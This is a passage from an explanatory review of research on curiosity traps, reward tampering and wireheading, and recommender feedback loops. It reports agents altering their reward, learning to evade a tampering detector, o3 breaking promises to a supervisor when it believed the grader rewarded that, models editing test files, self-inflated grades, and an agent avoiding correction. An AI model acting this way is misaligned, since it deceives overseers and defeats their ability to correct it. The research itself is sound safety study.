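The study compared two curiosity methods, which differ in how they simplify each image before a prediction network tries to predict it. One passes the image through a network with fixed random weights. The other learns which image features help to identify the action the agent has just taken. This second method tends to keep what the agent can influence and drop the rest, so it should ignore a television that changes by itself, but it has much less protection against one that the agent controls.

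With only the task reward, the agent never found the goal. With either kind of curiosity added and no television, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The television drastically slowed learning under both methods, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training. Burda and colleagues reported these results as learning curves, not success rates. The late recoveries fit a fixed attraction to the television better than a growing one, because an agent that valued each press more than the last should have become harder to draw away.

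### Traps that nobody built

Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity Through Reachability*, found similar behaviour in mazes without a television. Their agents could move, turn and fire a weapon, the simulator's standard actions. They tried an existing curiosity method from 2017, which also keeps the features that help identify the agent's actions. The agent learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition, because firing produced images the network could not predict.

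When the researchers removed the task reward, the curious agent explored less than an agent with no reward of any kind. It scored 72 on a measure of the floor area covered, while the agent without curiosity scored 191. Taking away the weapon, which had been an easy source of prediction errors, barely helped, with scores of 87 and 217 respectively. From videos, the researchers suspected that the curious agent was now getting prediction errors by staying close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view most.

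An agent caught in a trap can also appear to be succeeding. In the Atari game *Bank Heist*, the player drives a getaway car around a maze, robbing banks and dropping dynamite to stop the police. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports that a curious agent kept driving in and out of the maze while dropping dynamite. Each exit moved the banks to random places, and the network could not predict where they would appear or when the dynamite would explode. Banks sometimes appeared on top of the car, so the agent's score rose while the area it explored fell sharply.

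### Rewarding only what takes effort to reach

Savinov and colleagues address this by rewarding an observation only if the agent would need many steps to reach it from anything it has already seen. Firing changes what the agent sees, but the new observation is one step away from the old one, so it should earn no reward.

For this method, Savinov and colleagues train a network to predict whether two images are only a few steps apart. The training pairs come from the agent's own exploration, some close together in time and some far apart. During an episode, the agent keeps a memory of up to 200 observations. It compares each new observation with those in memory, receives a bonus if the new one seems far from nearly all of them, and then stores it. The memory starts empty in each episode.

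On the test without any task reward, this agent covered an area of 475, more than six times as much as the older method. It was also far better at finding goals in mazes where the agent never starts in the same room as the goal. The table gives those scores, at 10 points for each goal reached within two minutes, and the results of a test with a randomised television that filled the lower right quarter of the agent's view. In one version the television's noise changed at every step, and in the other it changed only when the agent used a special action.

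| What the agent earns a bonus for | No television | Noise changes by itself | Agent changes the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.6 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| Prediction error | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Hard-to-reach observations (network trained beforehand) | 24.7 | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| Hard-to-reach observations (network trained during play) | 40.5 | 26.0 | 12.5 |
| New floor area, using its true position | 54.3 | 35.5 | 35.4 |

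With the television added, the older kind of curiosity slightly reduced performance instead of slightly improving it. The new method still performed best, but its performance also dropped a lot.

Attraction to the television explains only part of these losses. The agent in the last row earns its bonus from its true position, so the pictures on the television can't increase that bonus, but the agent still lost about a third of its score. Having a quarter of the screen flicker presumably makes the maze harder for any agent to navigate.

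The last two columns are the closest thing here to a test of control. Letting the agent change the noise made no difference to the agent in the last row, but it cut the score of the best version of the new method from 26.0 to 12.5. The network's training may explain this. Noise that changes at every step carries no information about distance, so the network can learn to ignore it. When only the agent can change the noise, two images with the same pattern were probably close together in time, so the network can learn to use the pattern to estimate distance. Changing the noise would then make the agent's surroundings look far from everything in its memory. If so, control over the noise made the bonus easier to trigger falsely without strengthening the agent's preference for it.

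The method also makes the opposite mistake because it relies on appearance. It counts different rooms as one if they look the same, as Ermolov and Sebe (2020) point out in *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*.

### Discounting noise

Other remedies keep the prediction network but are designed to avoid rewarding the agent for errors that learning cannot remove. The screen that shows 0 or 1 at random is a useful test of these remedies, because each press should eventually earn no reward.

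Pathak and colleagues train five prediction networks on different samples of the agent's experience and reward the agent when their predictions differ. The predictions differ in a new corridor. At the random screen, all five networks eventually predict 0.5, so the reward falls to zero even though every prediction is wrong. In a copy of Burda and colleagues' maze, this agent does about as well as the older kind of agent when there is no television, and better when there is one.

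Mavor-Parker and colleagues train one network to predict both the next observation and the size of its own unavoidable error, which they subtract from the reward. At the random screen, the actual and expected errors are both 0.25, so the reward is zero. In their small grid mazes, a noisy action had almost no effect on the resulting agent. They caution that the estimate of unavoidable error may be unreliable in unfamiliar places, which a curious agent is meant to explore.

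A third approach rewards the agent when the network's predictions improve. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, compare the network's error with the error they would have expected before its latest round of training. The random screen gives no reward because the network never gets better at predicting it.

Hou and colleagues compared all three approaches in a simple driving task, in which the agent had an extra action that replaced its observation with random numbers. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited.

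| Curiosity reward | Without the noisy action | With the noisy action |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Error minus expected noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Disagreement among networks | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Improvement in prediction | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Their own method lost the least, but its lead over the disagreement method is well within the variation among its five runs, and it explored less when there was no noise. The poor result for subtracting expected noise may be due more to this set-up than to the idea, because that agent explored little even without the noisy action. Hou and colleagues also tested a 2025 method that, like Savinov and colleagues', rewards observations far in time from those in memory. In a task with handwritten digits, it never stopped favouring random changes over predictable ones. They describe the noisy-TV problem as still open.

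### Has the taste for novelty grown?

None of these experiments shows that a learned preference intensified. The agents had their noisy actions throughout training, so they could learn to choose them for the reward. The rule for calculating the reward stayed the same, and the agents found an easier way to earn it. Different rules greatly reduced the damage even though the noisy actions were still available, which also suggests that the problem was what the original rule rewarded.

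A curiosity reward could produce real intensification in one way, through rescaling. Burda and colleagues keep rewards on a steady scale by dividing them by a running estimate of how much they vary. If a system rescaled only the curiosity reward this way, each button press could gain weight relative to the task reward as the maze became predictable and the curiosity rewards shrank. The agent would then give up more of its task for the same random picture. But the rescaling would cause this change, and an agent that watched the screen without a button could show it too.

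A yoked experiment could separate the two. The experimenter would first train the agent with a screen that changes by itself, then add the button and compare how much task reward the agent and its passive partner each give up for one new picture.

### The delusion box

A television can fill only part of an agent's experience. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider the extreme case, in which an agent can rewrite everything it observes. In their thought experiment, a "delusion box" sits between the agent and the world and runs a program on each observation before the agent receives it. The agent can write any program for the box.

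The agents are idealised reasoners that consider every computable world consistent with their experience and choose whatever action has the highest expected value. Ring and Orseau assume that they have explored enough to suspect that the box exists. They argue that three kinds of agent would use it:

- A reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward at every step. This is tampering with the reward signal itself.
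- A goal-seeking agent checks its observations to see whether it has reached its goal. It programs the box to show the goal as reached whenever that is quicker than reaching it.
- A prediction-seeking agent earns its reward by predicting correctly, so it replaces the world with a sequence it can predict perfectly. It is the reverse of a curious agent, and would prefer a blank screen to a noisy one.

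For the reward-seeking agent, they work out how sure it must be. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let *m* be the average reward it expects without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least *p* per step, since it pays 1 if it exists. Not using it is worth at most *pm* + (1 − *p*), even if a world without a box would pay the maximum. The first exceeds the second once

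*p* > 1 / (2 − *m*)

An agent that expects an average of 0.5 will use the box by the time it is 67% sure the box exists. One that expects 0.9 may wait until it is 91% sure.

The fourth kind, a knowledge-seeking agent, tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. It learns nothing about the outside world from observations it wrote itself, so it would not use the box consistently. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

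*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that their arguments are not complete proofs, and that knowledge-seeking is too specialised a goal to solve the problem for the many other agents people might design.

The knowledge-seeking agent refuses the delusion box, but it can still get stuck watching random noise because it values improbable observations. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter explain in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) that seeking such observations amounts to seeking knowledge only in a deterministic world. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes a simulation with a source of random noise next to the agent's starting position. Two agents that sought improbable observations stopped exploring and watched the noise incessantly, while an agent that sought to reduce its own uncertainty explored normally.

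Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent's use of the box to human drug use, except that the agent can still reason and receive information about the world. The comparison also leaves out the growth in wanting that Robinson and Berridge consider central to addiction. The agent's values are fixed by assumption, and every use of the box gives it the same reward of 1. Only its confidence that the box exists increases.

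## Agents that can alter their reward signal

The delusion box was a thought experiment about idealised reasoners. In 2020, researchers at DeepMind built a simulated world in which ordinary learning agents could interfere with their own reward, because the world stored the reward in objects they could pick up.

Researchers often call this kind of interference wireheading, after the electrodes in the rats' brains in the 1954 experiment. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, the wider practice of exploiting flaws in a reward. An agent that scores points by repeatedly crossing the same checkpoint on a racetrack exploits a reward that works as built but measures the wrong thing, whereas a wireheading agent changes the recorded score directly.

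### Reward stored in the positions of blocks

Most simulations for reinforcement learning guarantee that the agent receives exactly the reward its designer specified. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, removed that guarantee. In their corrupt-feedback model, each step goes as follows:

1. The agent takes an action. It can also send a query, such as a question about how good some action would be.
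2. A supervisor, which may be a person or a program, answers with the true feedback *d*.
3. The answer travels through the agent's surroundings, which may alter it on the way.
4. The agent receives the observed feedback and learns from it.

The observed feedback is *c*(*s*, *k*, *d*), where *s* is the state of the surroundings after the agent's action, *k* is the query, *d* is the true feedback, and *c* describes how the state distorts that feedback. An agent can therefore raise its observed feedback either by earning better true feedback or by causing a state that inflates the observed feedback. The researchers judge the agent by a separate true reward, which it never sees.

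In REALab, an agent collects apples in three-dimensional rooms. A supervisor sets the reward by choosing the distance between two blocks. If the supervisor places them 1 unit apart, for a reward of 1, and the agent carries one of them 50 units further away, the agent reads a reward of about 51. Moving one of the blocks distorts only the next reading, while moving the other distorts all later readings.

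Small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. Kumar and colleagues describe how three agents behaved:

- An agent that learned from ordinary reward went straight to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples.
- An agent that received a score for the long-run value of each action, and maximised that score one step at a time, collected apples until its route took it close to a block. Then it picked up the block.
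- An agent that learned to copy a skilled player, whose recommended actions it read from the blocks, collected apples and left the blocks alone.

All three agents could reach the blocks, so access alone does not produce tampering. Tampering also requires a learning rule under which a distorted reading can strengthen the action that caused it.

### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) changed the learning rule to break this link. Usually, an agent picks up a block and then reads its score for doing so, but by then the block has moved and the score is wrong. A supervisor could prevent this by scoring every proposed action before the agent takes it, though the agent would have to wait for a score at each step.

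Decoupled approval gets a similar benefit without the wait. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It takes one and asks the supervisor about the other. Training then adjusts only the agent's tendency to choose the action it asked about.

Suppose that the supervisor gives 1 for collecting an apple and 0 for carrying a block, and that carrying a block adds 10 to whatever the agent reads. The agent spends half its time on each action. Under the usual arrangement, it reads 1 after collecting an apple and 10 after carrying a block, so it learns to carry blocks. With decoupling, the action it asks about doesn't depend on the action it is taking, so it is carrying a block during half of its questions about each. Questions about apples therefore return 6 on average and questions about blocks return 5. Apples score 1 higher, as in the supervisor's own scores.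 If the agent carried blocks 90% of the time, the averages would be 10 and 9, and the difference would still be 1.

Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. They found the following:

| What the agent learns from | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Reward it can alter | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
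| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward it cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gains nothing by moving blocks, so its 6% tampering rate presumably comes from bumping into them. Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the same level. In approval agents that used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%.

Most of the improvement came from replacing reward with approval, before decoupling. An approval agent considers one step at a time, so it has no reason to cross the room to reach a block and tampers only when one lies near its route. Decoupling then addresses those cases.

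The guarantee holds only if tampering shifts every score by the same amount. It fails if an action can raise the score for that action alone. For example, an assistant that persuaded its user that persuasion is good would raise the score for persuasion but not for other actions. The approval in these experiments also came from a network trained with access to the true reward. A human supervisor would have to predict the consequences of actions the agent never took, which is much harder.

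### Penalising tampering

A more obvious remedy is to detect tampering and punish it. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to recognise tampering, subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward in proportion to the network's confidence, and ended the episode if that confidence passed 50%. When they tried the detector on a separate agent that had already learned to tamper, it detected all of the tampering.

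An agent that trained against the detector learned to evade it. The agent moved back and forth between the two blocks, shifting each a little at a time, instead of carrying one straight to its destination. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without triggering the detector. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports a similar problem in language models, where penalties stopped the reward hacks that a monitor could detect, but the models still learned hacks it could not detect.

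The penalty changed which actions earned the second agent reward, and training strengthened the ones that still did. This can explain the agent's persistence without a stronger attachment to its reward. The same applies to the ordinary reward agent in the table. Its returns were roughly 300 times larger than those of the agent that could not alter its reward, which gave it a much larger incentive even if each unit of reward mattered no more than before. Both agents could also move the blocks throughout training, so their behaviour cannot show whether a previously learned preference intensifies when an agent gains control later.

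### When tampering always pays

Africa and Ting set out conditions under which tampering yields more reward than honest work. They assume that rewards range from 0 to 1, that tampering is always available and always yields 1, and that an honest action yields at most *r* on average, where *r* is less than 1.

Let *γ* be the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. An agent that tampers at every step earns a total of

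1 + *γ* + *γ*² + … = 1 / (1 − *γ*)

If the agent instead works honestly for one step and then does the best it can, it earns at most

*r* + *γ* / (1 − *γ*)

If a tampered step earns 1 and an honest step earns at most *r*, each choice to tamper gains at least 1 − *r*, however heavily the agent discounts future reward. With a discount factor *γ* of 0.9 and *r* of 0.8, tampering at every step is worth 10, taking one honest step first lowers this to at most 9.8, and working honestly at every step is worth at most 8.

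An agent gains more from tampering with its reward signal when it performs its task badly. If tampering raises the reward to 1 per step, an agent that receives 0.95 for doing its task gains 0.05, while one that receives 0.2 gains 0.8.

The argument relies heavily on the assumption that tampering carries no penalty and never fails. If each attempt reduced reward by 0.3, an agent that earned 0.8 without tampering would do better to keep working. The proof also concerns the policy that maximises observed reward, and doesn't show that training produces an agent with that policy. Africa and Ting tested whether it does, using language models that graded their own work.

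### Models that grade themselves

Two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, were trained on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. A program scored the summaries by how closely their wording matched a reference summary. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

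The experiment had three arms:

- In the control arm, the model answered and received a reward for the measured quality of its answer.
- In the arm with an ignored grade, the model answered and then graded its answer from 0 to 1, but the reward still came from measured quality.
- In the self-grading arm, the model answered and graded itself in the same way, and its grade was its reward.

On summarisation, Llama's reward in the self-grading arm rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy sat at about 0.05. In the control arm, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy:

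| Task | Grade sets the reward | Grade ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | about 0.92 | about 0.55 |
| Film reviews | about 0.20 | near zero or negative |

The ignored-grade arm isolates the effect of letting the grade control the reward. Both arms used the same two-step prompt and differed only in whether the grade had that control, so it must account for the 0.37 difference between 0.92 and 0.55. Small models may be bad at judging summaries, or asking a model for a grade may invite a high one. Either could explain the 0.55 in the ignored-grade arm, but both apply equally to the two arms and so can't explain the difference.

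Part of that difference comes from worse work. Inflation rises when quality falls as well as when grades rise, and Llama's summaries were much worse in the self-grading arm than in the control arm. The self-grading reward did not depend on measured quality, so little in the training kept the summaries good. A model could lose the skill this way without actively preferring grading to summarising. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can inflate its grades without losing its skill at the task.

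The pattern across tasks roughly fits the argument about 1 − *r*, since the models had the most to gain from inflating their grades where they did worst. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguity also matters, because the correct grade for a summary is much less obvious than for an answer to 3 + 4.

The experiment shows that models learn to tamper when tampering is rewarded, but not that control strengthened an earlier preference. The models in the self-grading arm had control from the first round, and training rewarded them for using it. Before that round, nobody measured what the models would give up for a high grade, and nobody tested them again after taking the control away.

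A yoked experiment could test for intensification. The experimenter would train a model on external reward until it consistently sought good grades, then make two copies that grade themselves. The first copy's grades would set its reward, and the second would receive the same rewards in the same rounds, regardless of its own grades. Before and after this phase, the experimenter would measure how much accuracy each copy gives up for a higher grade.

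### From small cheats to tampering

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) examined whether language models that learn minor forms of gaming go on to tamper with their reward. The researchers trained models on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious opportunities to game the reward, then gave them the chance to rewrite their own reward function, which none of the training had involved.

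Some models altered their reward signal. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate at less than 1% in the new settings. Neither retraining the models to behave well on the earlier tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour.

These models gained control over their reward after they had learned to game it, so training could not have taught them to tamper with it in this way. That makes the study more relevant to intensification than REALab or the self-grading experiment. However, a low rate of tampering shows only how often the models took the opportunity, not how much they would have given up for it. They may have valued reward only as much as before and occasionally noticed a new way to get it.

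Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of behaviours that could contribute to a loss of control. They judged this study weak evidence for reward hacking because the models rarely tampered and the artificial series of training tasks may not arise naturally. The study shows that gaming can spread to tampering, but not how often this would happen in ordinary training.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar progression, in which models move from exploiting their evaluators' biases to altering test suites and observation channels as optimisation intensifies. Harder optimisation finds more ways to earn the same reward, so this progression, though it resembles escalation, doesn't require a stronger preference for that reward.

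Models can also end up with inflated observations without any training on the task. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a set of small grid worlds into text. In one, the agent should water tomatoes, but it can use a bucket to make every tomato look watered. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had an average observed reward of 13.26 but a true performance of 3.41. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. The prompt never mentioned tomatoes or rewards, so GPT-5-mini may have used the bucket without aiming at the reward.

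### Does reward become the goal?

Calling these agents "reward-seeking" suggests that they want reward. Researchers disagree about whether training gives them that goal, and the answer affects what it would mean for their preferences to intensify.

One view is that reward shapes habits. In a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm, the update after each action is

change in parameters = *α* × reward × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

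where *α* sets the size of the step, π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in situation *s*, and ∇ log π is the direction that makes the action more likely. Reward multiplies the update. It strengthens whatever led to the action, and the policy need not contain any notion of reward. The alignment researcher Alex Turner made this case in 2022. On this view, an agent that has learned to push diamonds wants, if anything, diamonds. A switch that raised the reward counter would mean nothing to it unless it happened to press the switch during training and had the habit strengthened.

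Some of Çağatan and Zhao's results fit this view. They trained small Qwen2.5 models to cross an island to a goal without falling into the water. Most learned to head for the water, because they confused it with the goal and because a short episode lost fewer points than a long one spent wandering. Training reinforced the first behavior that scored slightly better, and these models never found the much larger reward for reaching the goal. But a planner aiming for reward could make the same mistake if it misunderstood the map, so the result doesn't rule out such a planner.

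The opposing view starts from the variety of tasks in modern training. In nearly all of them, a model can earn high reward by working out what the grader will reward and doing that. A model that knows how companies train models could discover this strategy, and training would then strengthen it across these tasks. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accept that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward. They still expect many models to learn to pursue the grader's approval, either as an end in itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

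### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An agent with a fixed habit of good behaviour and an agent that seeks its grader's approval will behave identically as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty, while the other's described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

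Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. They could keep the promise or break it to finish the task. The researchers ran this experiment on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from one reinforcement learning run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise when the grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
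|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A simple habit of keeping or breaking promises cannot explain the late version's behaviour, because its choice depended on what it believed the grader wanted. A learned habit of finding out what the grader wants and doing it could explain the behaviour, but such a habit differs little in practice from a goal.

The late version might have learned the documents better. To check, Højmark and colleagues used documents in which many different pairs of authorities disagreed about coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The models sided with the grader more often as training went on. Their choices changed comparatively little when the disagreement was between users and company leaders, or between either of them and EU law. If the models were only learning the documents better, their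 choices for those pairs should have changed as well.

This is the best evidence in this area that a preference itself grew stronger. The late version of the model was far more willing than the early version to break a promise for the grader's approval. Both versions had the same options, so easier access cannot explain the change. But the preference grew with more reinforcement learning, and the researchers gave the model no new control over its reward between the two tests. The evidence also comes from only one training run.

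A second test in the same study comes closer to testing control. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had trained two models on coding tasks where they could edit the files that tested their work, and both had learned to do so. Højmark and colleagues compared these models with the originals on a question of coding style. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, to 86 in the trained version. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

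In this experiment, the models controlled their feedback for a period, and afterwards they followed the grader more on a test where that control gave them no advantage. The experiment did not compare them with a yoked partner, or even with a copy that did the same coding tasks with the test files locked. The o3 results suggest that reinforcement learning increases grader-following by itself, so the effect of control could be large, small or zero.

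*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that models scored worse on tests of misaligned behaviour once they began to hack their reward during training, while models that never learned to hack did not get worse. The hacking therefore seems to have contributed to the change, although the runs that discovered it may have differed in other ways. When the training prompts presented hacking as acceptable, models that learned to hack scored about as well as those that never did. What a model learns from tampering may therefore depend on how it interprets the act as well as on the reward it earns.

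### Judging plans by the current reward

If an agent plans to maximise reward, its designers can still choose which reward function it uses to compare plans. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid in which the agent can change its own reward function. The function at first mistakenly gives 1 for each rock in the goal area and −1 for each diamond. Special tiles flip these signs when the agent stands on them. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects both values.

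Take two plans, and count the reward per step once the objects are in place:

| Plan | Reward the agent would receive | Score by the current reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Bring in one rock | 1 | 1 |
| Flip the sign for diamonds, then bring in one rock and one diamond | 2 | 0 |

A standard agent compares the rewards it would receive, so it flips the sign. The alternative is an agent that scores every imagined future with its current reward function, an idea Everitt and colleagues trace to a 2007 proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The current function still gives a diamond −1, so the agent gains nothing by flipping the sign.

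But if the agent foresees that a corrected reward function would lead it to remove its rocks, it will avoid the user and keep its mistaken preference. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe a version that plans as though its current reward function will guide all its future actions. This version has no reason to avoid the user or seek out the tiles, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds as intended.

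One condition of the guarantee is that no other people or machines react to the contents of the reward function. If they did, the agent could have reason to change it to influence them. The design also does not stop an agent from feeding false observations to an intact reward function, as it could with the delusion box. Everitt and colleagues treat that as a separate problem with its own solution.

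Control over reward could also produce real intensification in the grid. Suppose the reward function correctly gives 1 for each diamond and 1 for each completed delivery, and a new tile multiplies the reward for diamonds by 100. A standard agent that expected to gather any diamonds would step on the tile, and would then give up as many as 100 deliveries for a diamond instead of one. Its preference for reward would be unchanged, but its preference for diamonds would be 100 times stronger without further training. An agent that judged plans by its current reward function would have no reason to use the tile, because a diamond would still be worth only one delivery.

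## Recommender systems that learn from the behaviour they cause

A recommender system rewarded for clicks usually can't tamper with the click counter, but it can influence the people who click. It chooses which videos, articles or posts they see, then trains on how they respond. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the inputs it later acts on or learns from.

A recommender system learns what a person tends to click on, and the person's tastes may shift with what the system shows. The preferences of both could intensify. The system might pursue clicks more strongly once it can change its audience, and the person might come to like a topic more after choosing it many times. Either change could fill a feed with a single topic, but this could also happen if the person's tastes never change and the system estimates them wrongly.

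### How a slight lean grows

Suppose a news app shows a reader 200 articles a day, at first half on politics and half on sport. The reader clicks on 55% of the politics articles and 45% of the sport articles, so politics gets 55 clicks and sport gets 45. The app divides the next day's feed in the same proportion as those clicks, showing 110 articles on politics and 90 on sport. The reader's tastes have not changed, but politics now gets 60.5 clicks on average and sport 40.5. Politics takes up about 60% of the feed on the third day and 88% on the eleventh.

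The app's mistake is counting clicks without adjusting for how many articles it showed. Dividing clicks by articles shown would give click rates of 55% and 45% every day, so there would be no reason to keep changing the feed.

Now the reader changes too. The reader's lean towards politics starts at 5 percentage points above an even 50%. Each day this lean grows by 20% times politics' share of the feed, so it grows by 10% when the feed is evenly split and by nearly 20% when the feed is almost all politics. The click rate for sport falls by as many points as the lean grows.

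| On day 11 | Politics' share of the feed | Chance of clicking a politics article |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 50% | 55% |
| Only the app learns | 88% | 55% |
| Only the reader changes | 50% | 63% |
| Both | 98% | 70% |

When only the app learns, the reader clicks on 97 politics articles a day instead of 55, with no change in preference. When the reader's preference also changes, the two changes speed each other up, and the reader ends up more interested in politics than an even feed would have made them. A researcher could not tell these cases apart from click totals alone, but could show the reader the same even mix of articles on the first and last days and compare the click rates.

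### When interest runs to an extreme

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) similarly separates the two learners. It uses "echo chamber" for a change in a person's interest through repeated exposure, and "filter bubble" for a system's narrow selection of what to show.

In their simplest model, a system keeps showing a person the same item, and the person's interest *μ* changes at each step:

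*μ*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = (1 + *k*)*μ*<sub>*t*</sub> + *b*

Here *b* is a constant added to interest at each step, and *k* is the further change per unit of current interest. If *k* is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −*b*/*k*. If *k* is above 0, interest moves away from that point exponentially, upwards if it started above the point and downwards if it started below. With *b* at 0 and *k* at 0.1, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after 10 steps and to nearly 14,000 after 100. With *k* at −0.1, it shrinks to 0.35 after 10 steps.

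In reality, interest also changes by chance, so Jiang and colleagues prove two more general results. Interest is "weakly degenerate" if it is certain to stray arbitrarily far from its starting point at some time, even if it later returns. Apart from a technical condition, this requires only a level above which interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. Interest is "strongly degenerate" if it goes to an extreme and stays there. This also requires that the size of each change is limited, and that interest rises on average by at least some fixed amount per step when it is very high and falls on average by at least some fixed amount when it is very low.

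The weak condition is very easy to meet. Even an interest that tends to drift back towards the middle can meet it, because a long enough run of chance increases will happen eventually, perhaps after millions of years. The strong condition is the worrying one, and only evidence from real people can show whether their interests meet it.

Jiang and colleagues also simulated a user choosing from 100 items, shown five at a time, over 5,000 steps. Clicking increased the user's interest in some items and reduced it in others. They compared five recommenders, and all except the random one quickly narrowed the feed to about five items. A recommender given the user's exact current interests pushed those interests to extremes faster than two standard algorithms that learned from clicks. Adding a little noise to this information sped this up, because the recommender then happened to show items for which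 interest grew even faster. Larger amounts of noise slowed it down.

A steady supply of new items can prevent runaway interest, because the system then doesn't have to show any one item indefinitely. In the simulation, this worked for the random recommender and the two learning algorithms, but not for the recommender with perfect knowledge. Real platforms add items constantly, but the model's "items" can also be whole categories, and a new article about politics does little to make a feed full of politics more varied.

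The model treats items as unrelated, whereas real systems predict that someone who likes one video will like similar ones. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, studied a common type of system that describes each user and item with a list of numbers and predicts clicks from how well the lists match. They assumed that people's liking for an item shifts a little further in the direction the system already predicts. They proved that, under mild conditions, the numbers describing the user then keep growing without reaching a stable point. In their simulations, the system increasingly showed objectionable items to users with some interest in them, even when these made up only 0.1% of the collection. It reached these items through milder ones that resembled them.

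### Incentives that a learner never discovers

A system can have an incentive to change its audience without ever learning to do so. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own outputs. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better, by making people more predictable, or by driving away those who are hard to predict. Auto-induced shifts can also be useful, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts.

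Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve the learner's score. The incentive is "revealed" if the learner would pick up that behaviour given unlimited capacity and training, and "hidden" if it would not.

Their prediction test shows how an incentive can be present but hidden. At every step, a learner guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each at that step is 0. But if it guesses above 0.5 for the first number, the second will have no randomness at the next step. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1 and the score is the squared error. Guessing 0 for both gives an average error of 2 per step. Always guessing 0 for the second and just over 0.5 for the first raises the average error on the first from 1 to about 1.25, but removes the error on the second from the next step on, so the total falls to about 1.25.

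Ordinary training doesn't produce this strategy because it adjusts each guess to reduce the error at the current step, and the strategy only helps at the next step.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that developers use to tune a learner's settings. It trains many copies of the learner, regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, and then makes random changes to the settings. A copy that happens to guess above 0.5 gets a lower error later, so the outer loop duplicates it. With large populations, learners often ended up guessing above 0.5, although nobody had changed how the error was calculated.

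In another test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains one point at the next step. The researchers set the agent to consider only its immediate reward, so it should never cooperate, but population-based training often produced cooperation. An ordinary Q-learning agent without that outer loop also cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its moves, so it mostly cooperated just after it had already cooperated, when rewards were higher.

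Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news feed with several types of user. A small neural network predicts which kind of article each visitor will click on and puts that kind at the top. Seeing the top article always increases that user type's interest in its topic, and makes users of that type more or less likely to return depending on how much they like the article. The audience therefore always shifts somewhat, and the researchers tested whether population-based training would increase the shift.

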